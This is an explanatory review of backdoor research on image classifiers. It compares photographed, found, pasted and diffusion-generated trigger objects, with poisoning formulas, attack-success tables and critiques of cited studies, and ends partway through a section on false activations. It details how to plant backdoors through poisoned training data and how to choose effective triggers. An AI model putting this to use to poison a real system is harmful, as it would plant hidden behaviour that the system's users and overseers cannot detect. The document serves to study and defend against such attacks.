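# Synthetic images in place of photographed triggers in backdoor research on image classifiers

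## Backdoors, trigger objects and image generators

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "chair". Developers train it on labelled pictures by adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, until its answers match the labels. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or object chosen by the attacker. The classifier works normally on all other pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers who study backdoors and defences against them need many pictures that contain the trigger. They have usually pasted a pattern into image files or photographed a real object, but since about 2023 some have used image generators instead.

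In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration with pictures of US traffic signs. They took images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and included these copies in the training data with the label "speed limit". The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence about how such triggers work in the physical world, but later work with generated images has also trained on artificial triggers and tested on photographed ones, on a larger scale.

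Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the network on the victim's behalf. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can add a few pictures to the training set but knows nothing else about the data or the model. An attacker can also change the parameters of a finished model directly, as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains. This method needs no poisoned pictures, so image generators matter mainly for attacks that work through training data.

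### A five-class example

In *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, Yang, La and colleagues (2023) worked with a classifier for dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs. One of their triggers was a tennis ball. A triggered image is any image that contains the trigger, whether photographed, edited or generated. The target class, to which the backdoored model assigns triggered images, was "dog". An attacker could collect pictures of cats, bags, bottles and chairs that each include a tennis ball, label them all "dog" and mix them into the training set. This is called dirty-label poisoning because the poisoned images carry a wrong label. Anyone who looked through the files would find a chair labelled "dog" and could remove it.

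In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images keep a correct label. The attacker here might add only pictures of dogs with tennis balls, labelled "dog". These images pass inspection, but the attack is harder to make work because the classifier can learn the label from the dog, with little reliance on the ball. Clean-label attackers therefore usually alter the images further. Abbasi and colleagues describe poisons that combine a correct label with small adversarial changes to the pixels, or with images from a generative model.

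Why does mislabelling plant a backdoor at all? Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives low probability to the labelled class. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the objective for a poisoned training set as two sums:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{loss on poisoned pairs}}$$

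Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for a clean image with its correct label $y_i$, $x'_j$ for a triggered image and $y_t$ for the target class. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. If a classifier without the backdoor assigns a 2% probability to "dog" for an image of a cat with a tennis ball, the loss for that label is about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1.

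Both sums use the same parameters. The classifier must label a cat without a ball "cat" and a cat with a ball "dog", so a classifier that gives both the same label has a high loss on one or the other. It can make both losses small only by using some feature that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. The attacker intends that feature to be the ball, but any other consistent difference between the two groups of images would lower the loss just as well.

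A backdoor reduces a classifier's accuracy on clean images only a little. Wenger and colleagues found that the clean loss of their backdoored face-recognition models fell during training much as it did in models without a backdoor, and that the models also learned the backdoor at learning rates low enough to fit the clean data. In one of the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

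### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poisoning rate is the share of training images that are poisoned. With $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned images,

$$\rho = \frac{m}{n+m}.$$

If the five-class training set holds 1,900 clean images and 100 mislabelled ones with tennis balls, the poisoning rate is 100/2,000, or 5%. Some papers calculate the rate differently. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies of a fraction of the original training images and kept the originals, so their "10%" is about 9.1% of the enlarged set. The difference is small at low rates and grows as the rate rises.

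Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without the trigger:

$$\text{CA} = \Pr\,[\,f_\theta(x) = y\,],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a test image $x$ and $y$ is the correct class. If the classifier gets 465 of 500 ball-free test images right, its clean accuracy is 93%. Test images normally come from the same collection as the training images. When the researcher takes new photographs for the purpose, the same calculation gives the real clean accuracy.

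The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\,[\,f_\theta(x') = y_t\,],$$

where $x'$ is a triggered test image. Take 200 test images with tennis balls, fifty each of cats, bags, bottles and chairs. If the classifier calls 160 of them dogs, the ASR is 80%. When the test images are photographs of the real object, the figure is the real ASR.

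This definition can mislead because the formula in Abbasi and colleagues uses pictures from the whole test set, including the target class. If fifty pictures of dogs with tennis balls were added to the 200 above and the classifier called them all dogs, the ASR would rise to 210/250, or 84%, though the backdoor would be no stronger. A perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 50/250, or 20%. Something similar seems to explain why the backdoor-free models in Wenger and colleagues, which were trained to recognise ten people, had an ASR of about 10%. An ASR therefore needs a baseline, obtained by running the same test images through a classifier trained without the poison.

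### Digital and physical triggers

A digital trigger is one that the attacker adds to the image file, such as a block of coloured pixels in a corner. A short script can add an identical trigger to a million images. But to use the trigger, the attacker has to alter the image file between the camera and the classifier. A physical trigger is a real object in front of the camera, such as a tennis ball. Anyone can carry one into view, which makes this the more plausible attack on a door camera or a car. Existing defences also handle physical triggers worse. Wenger and colleagues tried four defences designed around digital triggers, and all four performed poorly against physical ones.

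A physical trigger looks different from one photograph to the next. A tennis ball may fill half the frame or only a few dozen pixels, and it may be shaded, blurred, partly hidden, or yellow or grey depending on the light. Even Gu and colleagues, who scaled their yellow square to the size of each traffic sign, could not tilt it to match the sign's angle because their data did not record the angle. A classifier trained on pictures of the ball in one pose on one lawn may have learned to respond to the pose or the lawn instead of the ball. The ball also has to appear with several classes. If every poisoned picture shows a cat, the classifier can meet the training objective by learning the combination of cat and ball, and a ball beside a bottle may not activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues therefore required the same object to appear across classes, and photographed their ten volunteers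 indoors and outdoors against different backgrounds.

Chen and colleagues saw this variety in a small experiment with real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses, for a total of 50 pictures. For each test they held one person out, put the other four people's 20 photographs into the training set with the wrong label, and added between 0 and 180 images of faces with the glasses digitally edited in. They report that this attack needed both the real photographs and the edited images. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached an ASR of 100% once the training set included 20 edited images. The other three stayed below 100% even with 180. The same object clearly did not work equally well on every face, though five photographs per person are too few to rank the people.

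A physical-backdoor dataset must show the same object in many scenes with many subjects. Yang and colleagues calculate that poisoning 5% of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million pictures, would take 65,000 images containing the trigger. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) name access to such pictures as the limit on research in the area.

### How a generator makes or edits a picture

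Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) places them between the earlier variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks and the newer flow-matching models, and describes them as the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems. Yang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

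The training task is to recognise noise. A program takes a captioned picture and adds random noise to it, sometimes a faint grain, sometimes so much that the picture disappears. A neural network receives the noisy version, the noise level and the caption, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the truth:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

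In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the noise the program added, $z_t$ is the noisy picture at noise level $t$, $y$ is the caption, $\tau$ is a text encoder that turns the caption into vectors, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction.

To generate an image, the user runs the network on pure noise. The network uses the prompt to predict the noise in its input, and the program removes some of that noise and passes the result back to the network. This step typically repeats between 25 and 1,000 times, with shapes appearing first and then details. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt can produce thousands of images.

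The prompt steers every step through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each region of the half-finished picture draws on the words most relevant to it. With the prompt "a cat beside a tennis ball", for example, one patch of noise turns into fur and another into yellow felt. To save computation, Rombach and colleagues run the whole process on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder shrinks each side by a fixed factor (a factor of eight reduces 512 by 512 pixels to a 64 by 64 grid), the model removes the noise on the small grid, and a decoder expands the result to full size. Flow-matching models learn a path from noise to picture differently and, by Shirvani's account, need fewer steps.

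Text-to-image generation produces a whole new image from a written description, without using earlier images. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) point out in *InstructPix2Pix* that the prompts "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" can produce very different cats. A researcher who generates a cat and then asks for the same cat with a tennis ball will probably get a different cat in a different setting.

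Text-guided editing changes an existing image by written instruction, here to add the trigger object. The user can describe the change itself, as in "Remove the hat", or the finished picture, as in "A puppy with a hat and a smile" (both examples from the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing*, 2024). To train an editor to follow instructions, Brooks and colleagues had a language model write more than 450,000 edits, had Stable Diffusion generate matching before-and-after pictures for each one, and trained a diffusion model on the pairs. Their network still begins from noise, but at each step it receives the original picture as well as the instruction. One setting keeps the result close to the original, and another enforces the instruction. The editor may leave out the ball if the first is too strong, or repaint the cat if the second is. Yang and colleagues used a later editor of the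 same type, which Geng, Yang and colleagues built to handle a range of vision tasks by written instruction (*InstructDiffusion*, 2023).

In an editor like that of Brooks and colleagues, the decoder produces the entire edited photograph, including the wallpaper far from the ball, even when only the ball looks changed. The file may therefore carry a generator trace, a statistical mark that an image generator leaves in its output and that a classifier may learn.

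### What synthetic images could replace

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) introduced the idea of inserting trigger objects this way, and claims to be the first work to create triggers for physical backdoor attacks with generative models. Yang and colleagues extended the idea into a procedure for building datasets. Such a dataset may or may not support the same conclusions about a physical backdoor as photographs of the real object would, depending on where in the experiment the synthetic images are used.

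Synthetic images can replace photographs in training. The researcher poisons the training set with generated or edited tennis balls, then tests the classifier on photographs of a real ball next to real cats and chairs. To show that this works, the researcher needs a high real ASR and good real clean accuracy. If the classifier has learned a generator trace instead of the ball, its real ASR will be low, because photographs carry no such trace. Real clean accuracy is especially important when the researcher has only the class names and must generate the clean pictures too. The whole classifier then depends on synthetic data, and the domain gap, the difference between a model's training images and the images it is used on, can make it less accurate on ordinary photographs without the ball. A researcher who wants to study defences also needs to compare this classifier with one that learned its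 backdoor from photographs, since two backdoors can respond to the same ball and still differ in how easily a defence finds them.

Synthetic images can replace photographs in testing. A researcher can take a classifier trained on photographs and test it on generated scenes that would be tedious to stage. The test is useful if the synthetic attack success rate (ASR) follows the real ASR from one classifier to the next, but a high synthetic ASR proves little by itself. If three classifiers have real ASRs of 90%, 60% and 30%, for example, synthetic ASRs of 85%, 58% and 33% would make the test useful. If the synthetic ASR is 95% for all three, perhaps because the generator always draws the trigger as a large ball in the foreground, the researcher cannot use the test to distinguish a strong backdoor from a weak one. The synthetic ASR can also be too low. If the ball is missing from a fifth of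 the images meant to contain it, a flawless backdoor will score about 80%.

Synthetic images can also replace photographs in both training and testing, which takes the least work but gives the least trustworthy results. The trace that a classifier may have learned from the training images is then also present in the test images, so a classifier that ignores tennis balls altogether could reach an ASR near 100%. Evidence supporting the other two replacements is not enough to support this one. Even if a synthetic test agrees with photographs for classifiers trained on photographs, those classifiers have not learned the trace, so the agreement doesn't show that the test is reliable for classifiers that have. Researchers still need photographs to check whether synthetic and real ASR agree for classifiers trained on synthetic images.

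## Photographing, finding or pasting triggers

To get triggered images without an image generator, a researcher can photograph the trigger object next to the things the classifier has to recognise, search existing collections for pictures that already contain it, or cut it out of one photograph and paste it into others. Generated images are worth using only if they give better results than these methods for the same effort, or similar results for less effort.

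### Photographing the object

The face-recognition dataset of Wenger and colleagues contains 3,205 phone photographs of ten volunteers. The volunteer wears no trigger in 535 of them and one of seven objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. A local ethics board approved the study before the researchers used the pictures, and every volunteer gave written consent.

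They trained three common architectures, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet. Each network had already been trained to recognise faces on a much larger collection, so the researchers retrained only its last two layers. They used 80% of the clean photographs for training, or about 428, so a poisoning rate of 25% needed only about 143 triggered photographs. They tested on the remaining photographs with the same trigger. They repeated each experiment with every volunteer as the target class and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the ASR first and the clean accuracy second, in per cent.

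| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 98 / 90 | 96 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 92 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 93 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 95 / 97 | 81 / 94 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 94 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 58 / 89 | 85 / 63 |

Of the 18 combinations that don't involve earrings, 17 have an ASR above 90%. These figures may be a little optimistic, because the training and test photographs show the same people and come from the same collection. As a partial check, the researchers filmed volunteers wearing the bandana with a different phone in a new setting, and the ASR on faces taken from the videos was still 95%. When they added unpoisoned pictures of 65 public figures to those of their ten volunteers, the ASR was 98% for the bandana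 and 91% for the sunglasses.

Wenger and colleagues attributed the earrings' poor performance to their position. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the classifier's answer highlighted the face even when the volunteer wore earrings. The researchers also considered two other explanations. The pretrained networks might have been poor at detecting earrings, but four other pretrained networks gave the same pattern. Hair might have hidden the earrings in some photographs, but when the researchers digitally added identical, unobstructed earrings to every volunteer, the ASR was still only 41%.

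They then tested this explanation by moving the triggers. When they digitally moved a pair of black earrings to the middle of the face, the ASR rose from 71% to 93%. Moving the sunglasses to the neck lowered it from 96% to 75%, and moving the bandana there lowered it from 99% to 68%. This is good evidence that position matters for face recognition. It may matter less for a classifier of cats and chairs, because the useful features aren't always in the same region of the image.

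With earrings as the trigger, DenseNet reached an 85% ASR but only 63% clean accuracy. Wenger and colleagues believe that these classifiers ignored the earrings and linked facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target class. The classifiers then also assigned many people without earrings to that class, so much of the 85% ASR may not be due to the trigger.

The same researchers also tried a yellow smiley sticker on nine kinds of object, including backpacks, laptops and coffee mugs. Clean accuracy and ASR both settled at around 90% once the poisoning rate passed 5%. The clean pictures came from ImageNet, but the researchers took the triggered ones in their own surroundings, so a classifier could have told the two groups apart by the camera or the room, without using the sticker. Photographing real objects avoids this problem only if the clean pictures come from the same cameras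 and places.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, describe a larger collection of the same type. Over two months they took 21,238 pictures of ten volunteers: 3,344 clean, 9,790 with one of seven triggers, and 8,104 to test for false activations. They needed the last group because their assumed attacker wants one particular person to pass for another, such as an employee who puts on special sunglasses and is identified as the chief executive. If ordinary glasses have the same effect, or the special ones also work for a colleague who borrows them, someone will probably notice and report it.

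To measure this, the researchers chose three lookalikes for each trigger, such as a hat of another shape or a headband of another colour. In one test, a backdoor meant for a fake beard responded to the lookalikes 50.8% of the time, while one meant for sunglasses did so 0.7% of the time. The researchers call their choice of lookalikes subjective, so sunglasses may not be the more specific trigger in general. Because a backdoor can respond to lookalikes, researchers need to photograph those as well as the trigger itself. The pictures for false activations make up 38% of the whole collection.

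Researchers may also have to take more photographs after testing an attack. *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on backdoors in object detectors (programs that locate and name the objects in a picture), reports that researchers who used a T-shirt as the trigger poisoned their data with many real photographs, then added more from situations where the attack had worked poorly.

### The cost of 65,000 photographs

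The 65,000 triggered images that Yang and colleagues calculated for ImageNet are enough if they replace clean images. A researcher who keeps all the clean images and adds the triggered ones needs about 68,400, because the dataset also grows.

Even 65,000 triggered photographs would be 24 times the number in the dataset of Wenger and colleagues. At the pace of Dao and colleagues, about 10,600 pictures a month, taking them would require roughly six months, and a second trigger would require another six. The variety of subjects is a harder problem than the number of pictures. Ten volunteers can put on sunglasses on request, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including tigers, Arctic foxes and carousels. An even spread would require about 65 triggered pictures per class, and it is impractical to photograph a tennis ball beside 65 Arctic foxes.

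Some physical backdoors need fewer photographs. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) planted some backdoors with only 26 to 30 mislabelled photographs, less than 0.3% of their training images. With a tennis ball as the trigger, 27 photographs were enough for an ASR of 73% to 90%, depending on how they trained the classifier. But that attack only had to make the classifier label cats as koalas. Taking photographs is reasonable for one attack on one class, but it becomes impractical when the backdoor has to work across hundreds of classes, or when the study compares several triggers and poisoning rates.

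### Finding triggers in existing collections

Large public collections contain many pictures with two or more objects. *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, by Wenger and colleagues, turns such pictures into poisoned ones by changing only the labels. For example, if a collection has pictures of tables and a researcher relabels those with a pencil on the table as "chair", the pencil becomes a physical trigger without anyone taking new photographs.

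The difficulty is to find an object that appears often enough with enough different classes. The method starts by counting, for every pair of classes $i$ and $j$, the images $M_{ij}$ that contain both. It then builds a graph in which each class is a point and a line joins two classes that share at least a minimum number of images, usually 15. A good trigger is a point with many lines. The simplest score adds up the shared images,

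$$c_i = \sum_j A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ equals $M_{ij}$ if a line joins the two classes and zero if it does not. Another score, betweenness, measures how often a class lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest routes from class $j$ to class $k$, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through class $i$. Jeans have a high score in Open Images, a public image collection with human-checked object labels, where they appear with guitars, horses, motorcycles and umbrellas, among other things. Of the four scores the researchers compared, betweenness gave the most consistent results across ImageNet and Open Images.

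The researchers then choose which classes to poison. If umbrellas and scarves often appear in the same pictures, the classifier may treat a scarf as a sign of the target class. The method therefore looks for the largest group of classes that all appear with the trigger but rarely with each other. An exact search is too slow for large graphs, so the program runs a faster approximate search several times.

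A candidate trigger counted only if at least five classes each had 200 clean and 50 triggered images. The researchers also removed human triggers such as eyes and hands, because these would activate the backdoor by accident. The remaining triggers included jeans, doormats and chain-link fences in ImageNet, and wheels, chairs and jeans in Open Images. The researchers then trained classifiers, mostly for ten classes, at a poisoning rate of 20%.

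With Open Images, the average ASR was 68%, and clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for classifiers without a backdoor. With ImageNet, the ASR was 58%, and clean accuracy was 70%, compared with 81%. Wenger and colleagues describe these classifiers as "behaviorally equivalent" to ones trained on purpose-made datasets, which is generous, since their own photographed triggers usually exceeded 90% ASR with a much smaller loss of accuracy. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because telling ten people apart under controlled conditions is easier than sorting pictures from the internet.

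Avoiding classes that appear together raised clean accuracy from 58% to 72% in Open Images and from 59% to 70% in ImageNet. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 63% to 68% in Open Images but fell from 71% to 58% in ImageNet, so a researcher who cares mainly about a strong backdoor might not avoid such classes in ImageNet.

The method also depends on the labels. ImageNet has only one per picture, so the researchers used another program's predictions of what else each picture contained. They set the confidence threshold by checking 20 pictures by hand. At the chosen threshold, the program falsely detected 14 objects and missed 16. Some "triggered" images from ImageNet therefore probably contain no trigger, and some "clean" ones probably do.

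The trigger in found pictures is also a whole category of object. An attacker with a photographed dataset can choose one pair of sunglasses, but a backdoor trained on found pictures has to respond to jeans of any cut and colour. Pictures of jeans usually show someone wearing them, so the classifier may respond partly to legs. A researcher who wants to study a tennis ball can use this method only if the collection contains enough pictures of tennis balls with objects from the classes the classifier is learning.

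### Pasting the object into photographs

Pasting lets the researcher choose the object while avoiding most of the photography. Gu and colleagues' yellow square was a simple example, and Chen and colleagues used both real and edited-in glasses. In their face-recognition study, Wenger and colleagues tested whether pasted objects could replace real ones in training. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out digitally and pasted them onto clean photographs of the volunteers.

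They trained classifiers on these edited pictures for five target classes, with poisoning rates from 0 to 40%, and tested them on photographs of people wearing the real objects. They report that the ASR on these photographs closely followed the ASR on pasted test images, though they plotted the results as curves and did not list exact figures. The classifiers must have learned something that the cut-out and the real object have in common. This experiment is the direct forerunner of training on generated triggers, since it uses an artificial object in training and a real one in testing. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues also mention an attack on lane detection for self-driving cars, in which other researchers poisoned the training data with digitally altered images and activated the backdoor with real traffic cones.

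Dao and colleagues published much less encouraging results in 2026. For the mislabelled training images, they compared photographs of the source class with the real object to clean images with a single digital picture of the object pasted in. They pasted the sunglasses and beard in the correct position on the face, and the tennis ball and phone at random places in pictures of cats. They then tested both kinds of classifier on photographs of the real object.

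They also trained each classifier in two ways. In linear probing, the pretrained network stays fixed and only a final layer learns the new classes. In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. The table gives the real ASR in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Trigger | Training method | Pasted in training | Photographed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Linear probing | 72.7 | 99.3 |
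| Sunglasses | Full fine-tuning | 17.3 | 99.5 |
| Fake beard | Linear probing | 85.7 | 99.7 |
| Fake beard | Full fine-tuning | 59.5 | 100.0 |
| Tennis ball | Linear probing | 72.6 | 89.9 |
| Tennis ball | Full fine-tuning | 26.6 | 73.0 |
| Phone | Linear probing | 35.0 | 77.9 |
| Phone | Full fine-tuning | 1.2 | 56.4 |

The photographs did better in every case, and by a wide margin under full fine-tuning. They had a small advantage because the test used all the photographs of the source class with the trigger, including those used in training. But those 27 pictures are only about 6% of the tennis-ball photographs (if the three objects in the animal dataset have roughly equal shares), far too few to explain a gap of 46 points.

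Dao and colleagues blame memorisation. The pasted ball has exactly the same pixels every time, so the network can learn just that picture, which no longer matches when a real ball changes in size, shape and lighting. This would also explain why full fine-tuning makes the problem worse. When every parameter can change, the network can build a detector for the exact cut-out. When only the final layer is trained, it can only use general features that a real ball is likely to produce as well.

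Both results could be right, because the experiments differed in several ways. Wenger and colleagues trained only the last two layers of their classifiers, which is closer to linear probing. Their poisoning rates went up to 40%, more than a hundred times the rates in the 2026 experiments. They also flipped, rotated and shifted their training pictures, which gave the pasted objects some variety. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. But success with pasted sunglasses in a mostly frozen face-recognition network is weak evidence that pasting works in general.

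A researcher can also vary the pasted trigger. *DETOUR* (2026), another paper on object detectors, used a mug captured from several viewpoints and inserted it at many positions and sizes. It reports that varying the position made the backdoor work across the whole image. If memorisation is the main problem, twenty different cut-outs of a tennis ball should work better than one. They would still lack the shadows and partial occlusion of a ball in a real scene, which a diffusion editor could in principle add.

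### Labour, control, consent and sharing

Pasting takes the least work when preparing training images, since a script can produce 65,000 of them from a few cut-outs. Finding triggers takes some computing and a lot of label checking, but it also provides photographs of real objects for testing. A researcher who pastes triggers must still photograph the real object for the test, but a few hundred test photographs are manageable even for a study that could never have photographed its training set.

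Photography gives the most control over the trigger. The researcher knows that the same pair of sunglasses appears in every picture and can ask for bad light or an awkward angle. With pasting, the researcher also chooses the object and its position, but the object keeps the light and angle of the photograph it was cut from. A researcher who searches existing collections can use only the images they contain.

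Consent matters most when the pictures show faces. Before collecting pictures of ten volunteers, Dao and colleagues went through an ethics review and got written permission from all ten, including permission to print the pictures in the paper. Pasting sunglasses onto public photographs would avoid recruiting volunteers for training, but it would produce altered pictures of people who never agreed to appear in a backdoor dataset. Found pictures raise a similar issue. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues acknowledge others' ethical concerns about ImageNet and Open Images, and warn that datasets taken from them may carry over their biases. Pictures of cats and tennis balls avoid most of these problems.

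These differences affect what other researchers can use. Both face datasets are stored on secure servers that only the researchers who collected them can access. Dao and colleagues released their code and animal pictures, but all the triggered pictures show cats. Other researchers can use them to study an attack on cats, but not to test whether a tennis ball would also work next to a dog or a chair. For found triggers, Wenger and colleagues published the search program, so anyone with a copy of ImageNet or Open Images can rebuild the datasets. The source pictures can disappear over time, however, and about 20,000 of the original 1.7 million in Open Images are no longer available. A pasted dataset is easy to share if the background pictures are free to copy, since the script and a folder of cut-outs are enough to recreate it.

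## Choosing the trigger object

An image generator lets a researcher use almost any object that has a name, without owning it or finding it in a collection. The choice of object still strongly affects how well the attack works. Earrings made a much weaker trigger than sunglasses in face recognition. Dao and colleagues found an even wider gap in their clean-label experiments, where their most effective method at its stronger setting reached an ASR of 85% to 100% with sunglasses across five pairs of people, but only 5% to 36% with a tennis ball across five pairs of animals. They suggest that sunglasses hide the eyes and nose, which matter most for recognising a face, while a ball next to a cat is too minor a feature to outweigh the cat. The tasks and networks also differed, so the object may not explain the whole gap.

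Researchers have usually chosen triggers by hand. Two groups working with generated triggers have automated the choice, mainly to find objects that look natural beside the things the classifier has to recognise.

### Listing candidates and trying them out

Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a two-step method in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers*. They first give the class names to GPT-4, a large language model, and ask for objects that could appear naturally with every class. For a collection of 11 kinds of food, they asked for a simple, real object that would look harmonious in every picture and was not itself one of the classes. GPT-4 returned 14 candidates.

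Wang and colleagues then test whether an image editor can draw each candidate object. The editor tries to insert the object into 15 pictures from every class, and GPT-4 checks whether it is present and fits the background. They keep a candidate if its insertion success rate, the share of attempted edits that pass this check, is above 0.5.

| Candidate | Insertion success rate | Candidate | Insertion success rate |
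|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 0.86 | Mint | 0.29 |
| Strawberry | 0.68 | Bowl | 0.24 |
| Herbs | 0.62 | Lemon slice | 0.19 |
| Blueberry | 0.62 | Flower | 0.19 |
| Red pepper | 0.38 | Napkin | 0.14 |
| Candle | 0.33 | Pink berries | 0.14 |
| Leaf | 0.29 | Ice cubes | 0.05 |

Only four candidates passed. Herbs passed but mint failed, and strawberries and blueberries passed but pink berries failed. The editor may handle some words better than others, or GPT-4 may be stricter about "mint" than about "herbs". The rate therefore depends on the wording, the editor and the checker as well as on the object.

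The published rates may also be less precise than they look. A test on 15 pictures from each of 11 classes, 165 in total, would measure a rate of 0.62 to within about 7 percentage points. But 13 of the 14 published rates match a count out of 21 (for example, 1/21 rounds to 0.05 and 13/21 to 0.62). If the test used only 21 pictures, the margin is about 21 points, and neither the herbs nor the red pepper is clearly above or below the threshold.

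To test whether this filter was useful, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with two rejected triggers, a food bag for pictures of dogs and a bowl for pictures of food. Both had a much lower ASR than the accepted triggers, but their classifiers also had fewer poisoned images to learn from. To reach a poisoning rate of 10%, the program tried to edit 15% of the images, with up to three attempts at each, but the actual rate was only 8.34% for the bowl and 0.91% for the food bag. The food bag may have failed simply because so few images contained it.

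The shortage follows from the insertion success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^3.$$

For the bowl, with $p = 0.24$, this is 56%, and 56% of 15% is 8.4%, almost exactly the published figure. By the same formula, a trigger needs a rate of only 0.31 to reach 10%, so the red pepper and the candle would have yielded enough images. With ten attempts per picture, even the napkin would have yielded enough. A threshold of 0.5 saves computing time, but a researcher who wants to study a napkin can usually run the extra attempts.

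Sometimes no object suits every class. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of animals and vehicles to examine this case. They tested a red flower in every picture, though it looked odd with some of the vehicles, and a collar that poisoned only the animals. Both had a high attack success rate in the poisoned classes.

### Asking about each picture

A list based on class names ignores the pictures' backgrounds. A book may suit a dog in a living room but not a dog in the sea. Yang and colleagues therefore show each picture to LLaVA, a vision-language model, and ask, "What are the 5 suitable objects to be added into the image?" They then count how often each object comes up for each class.

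They sort the results into three bands and recommend the moderate one, from 10% to 50%. They advise against an object above 50%, which has high compatibility, because it could activate the backdoor too often. An object below 10% has low compatibility and would look unnatural if it kept appearing in the poisoned data.

The researchers chose the book as a trigger with moderate compatibility, and it was among the top five suggestions for all five of their classes. They chose the tennis ball themselves, and it was not in the top five for any class, although "toy", one of the suggestions for dogs, might include it. The ball still worked better than the book on real photographs, so an effective trigger evidently does not need a moderate compatibility score.

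### What the percentages measure

Yang and colleagues define compatibility as the likelihood that an object appears together with the main subject, but their percentages measure how often LLaVA suggests adding the object. If a picture already contains a table, LLaVA is unlikely to suggest another, so an object that is present in nearly every picture could get a low score. The scores also depend on the number of objects requested. LLaVA has to name five even for a dog on an empty lawn, and if the researchers had asked for ten, many objects would have scored higher and some would have moved up a band.

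Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of LLaVA's suggestions may be illogical, such as a blanket or a pillow for dogs, because they say dogs do not naturally appear alongside these items. But many owners do see their dogs with blankets and pillows. Counting how often they appear together in photographs would be a better test than relying on LLaVA's suggestions or the researchers' intuition.

Such a count needs a collection with labels for all the objects in each picture, such as Open Images. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues already count the pictures $M_{ij}$ that contain both class $i$ and object $j$. Dividing by $N_i$, the number of pictures that contain class $i$, gives the share

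$$q_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{N_i}.$$

For example, if 240 of 3,000 pictures of chairs also contain a book, the share is 8%. The researcher can put Yang and colleagues' question to LLaVA for the same 3,000 pictures and repeat the comparison for a few dozen objects. If LLaVA's percentages rank the objects in roughly the same order as the shares counted in the photographs, they are useful for shortlisting, though the bands would need new limits. If the order is different, the percentages are a poor guide to how often an object would turn up by chance.

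The count is inexact because labels often miss small objects in the background, so the researcher should check a few hundred pictures by hand. Pictures from the internet may also differ from those the classifier will process. For example, books could be common in online photographs of chairs but almost absent from a door camera's pictures.

### How often an ordinary object activates the backdoor

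A false activation is an assignment to the target class caused by something other than the intended trigger. If the attacker's trigger is a tennis ball, a ball that happens to be lying on someone's lawn can cause one. When a share $q$ of ordinary pictures contains such an object, the share that the backdoor sends to the target class is about

$$q \times \text{ASR}.$$

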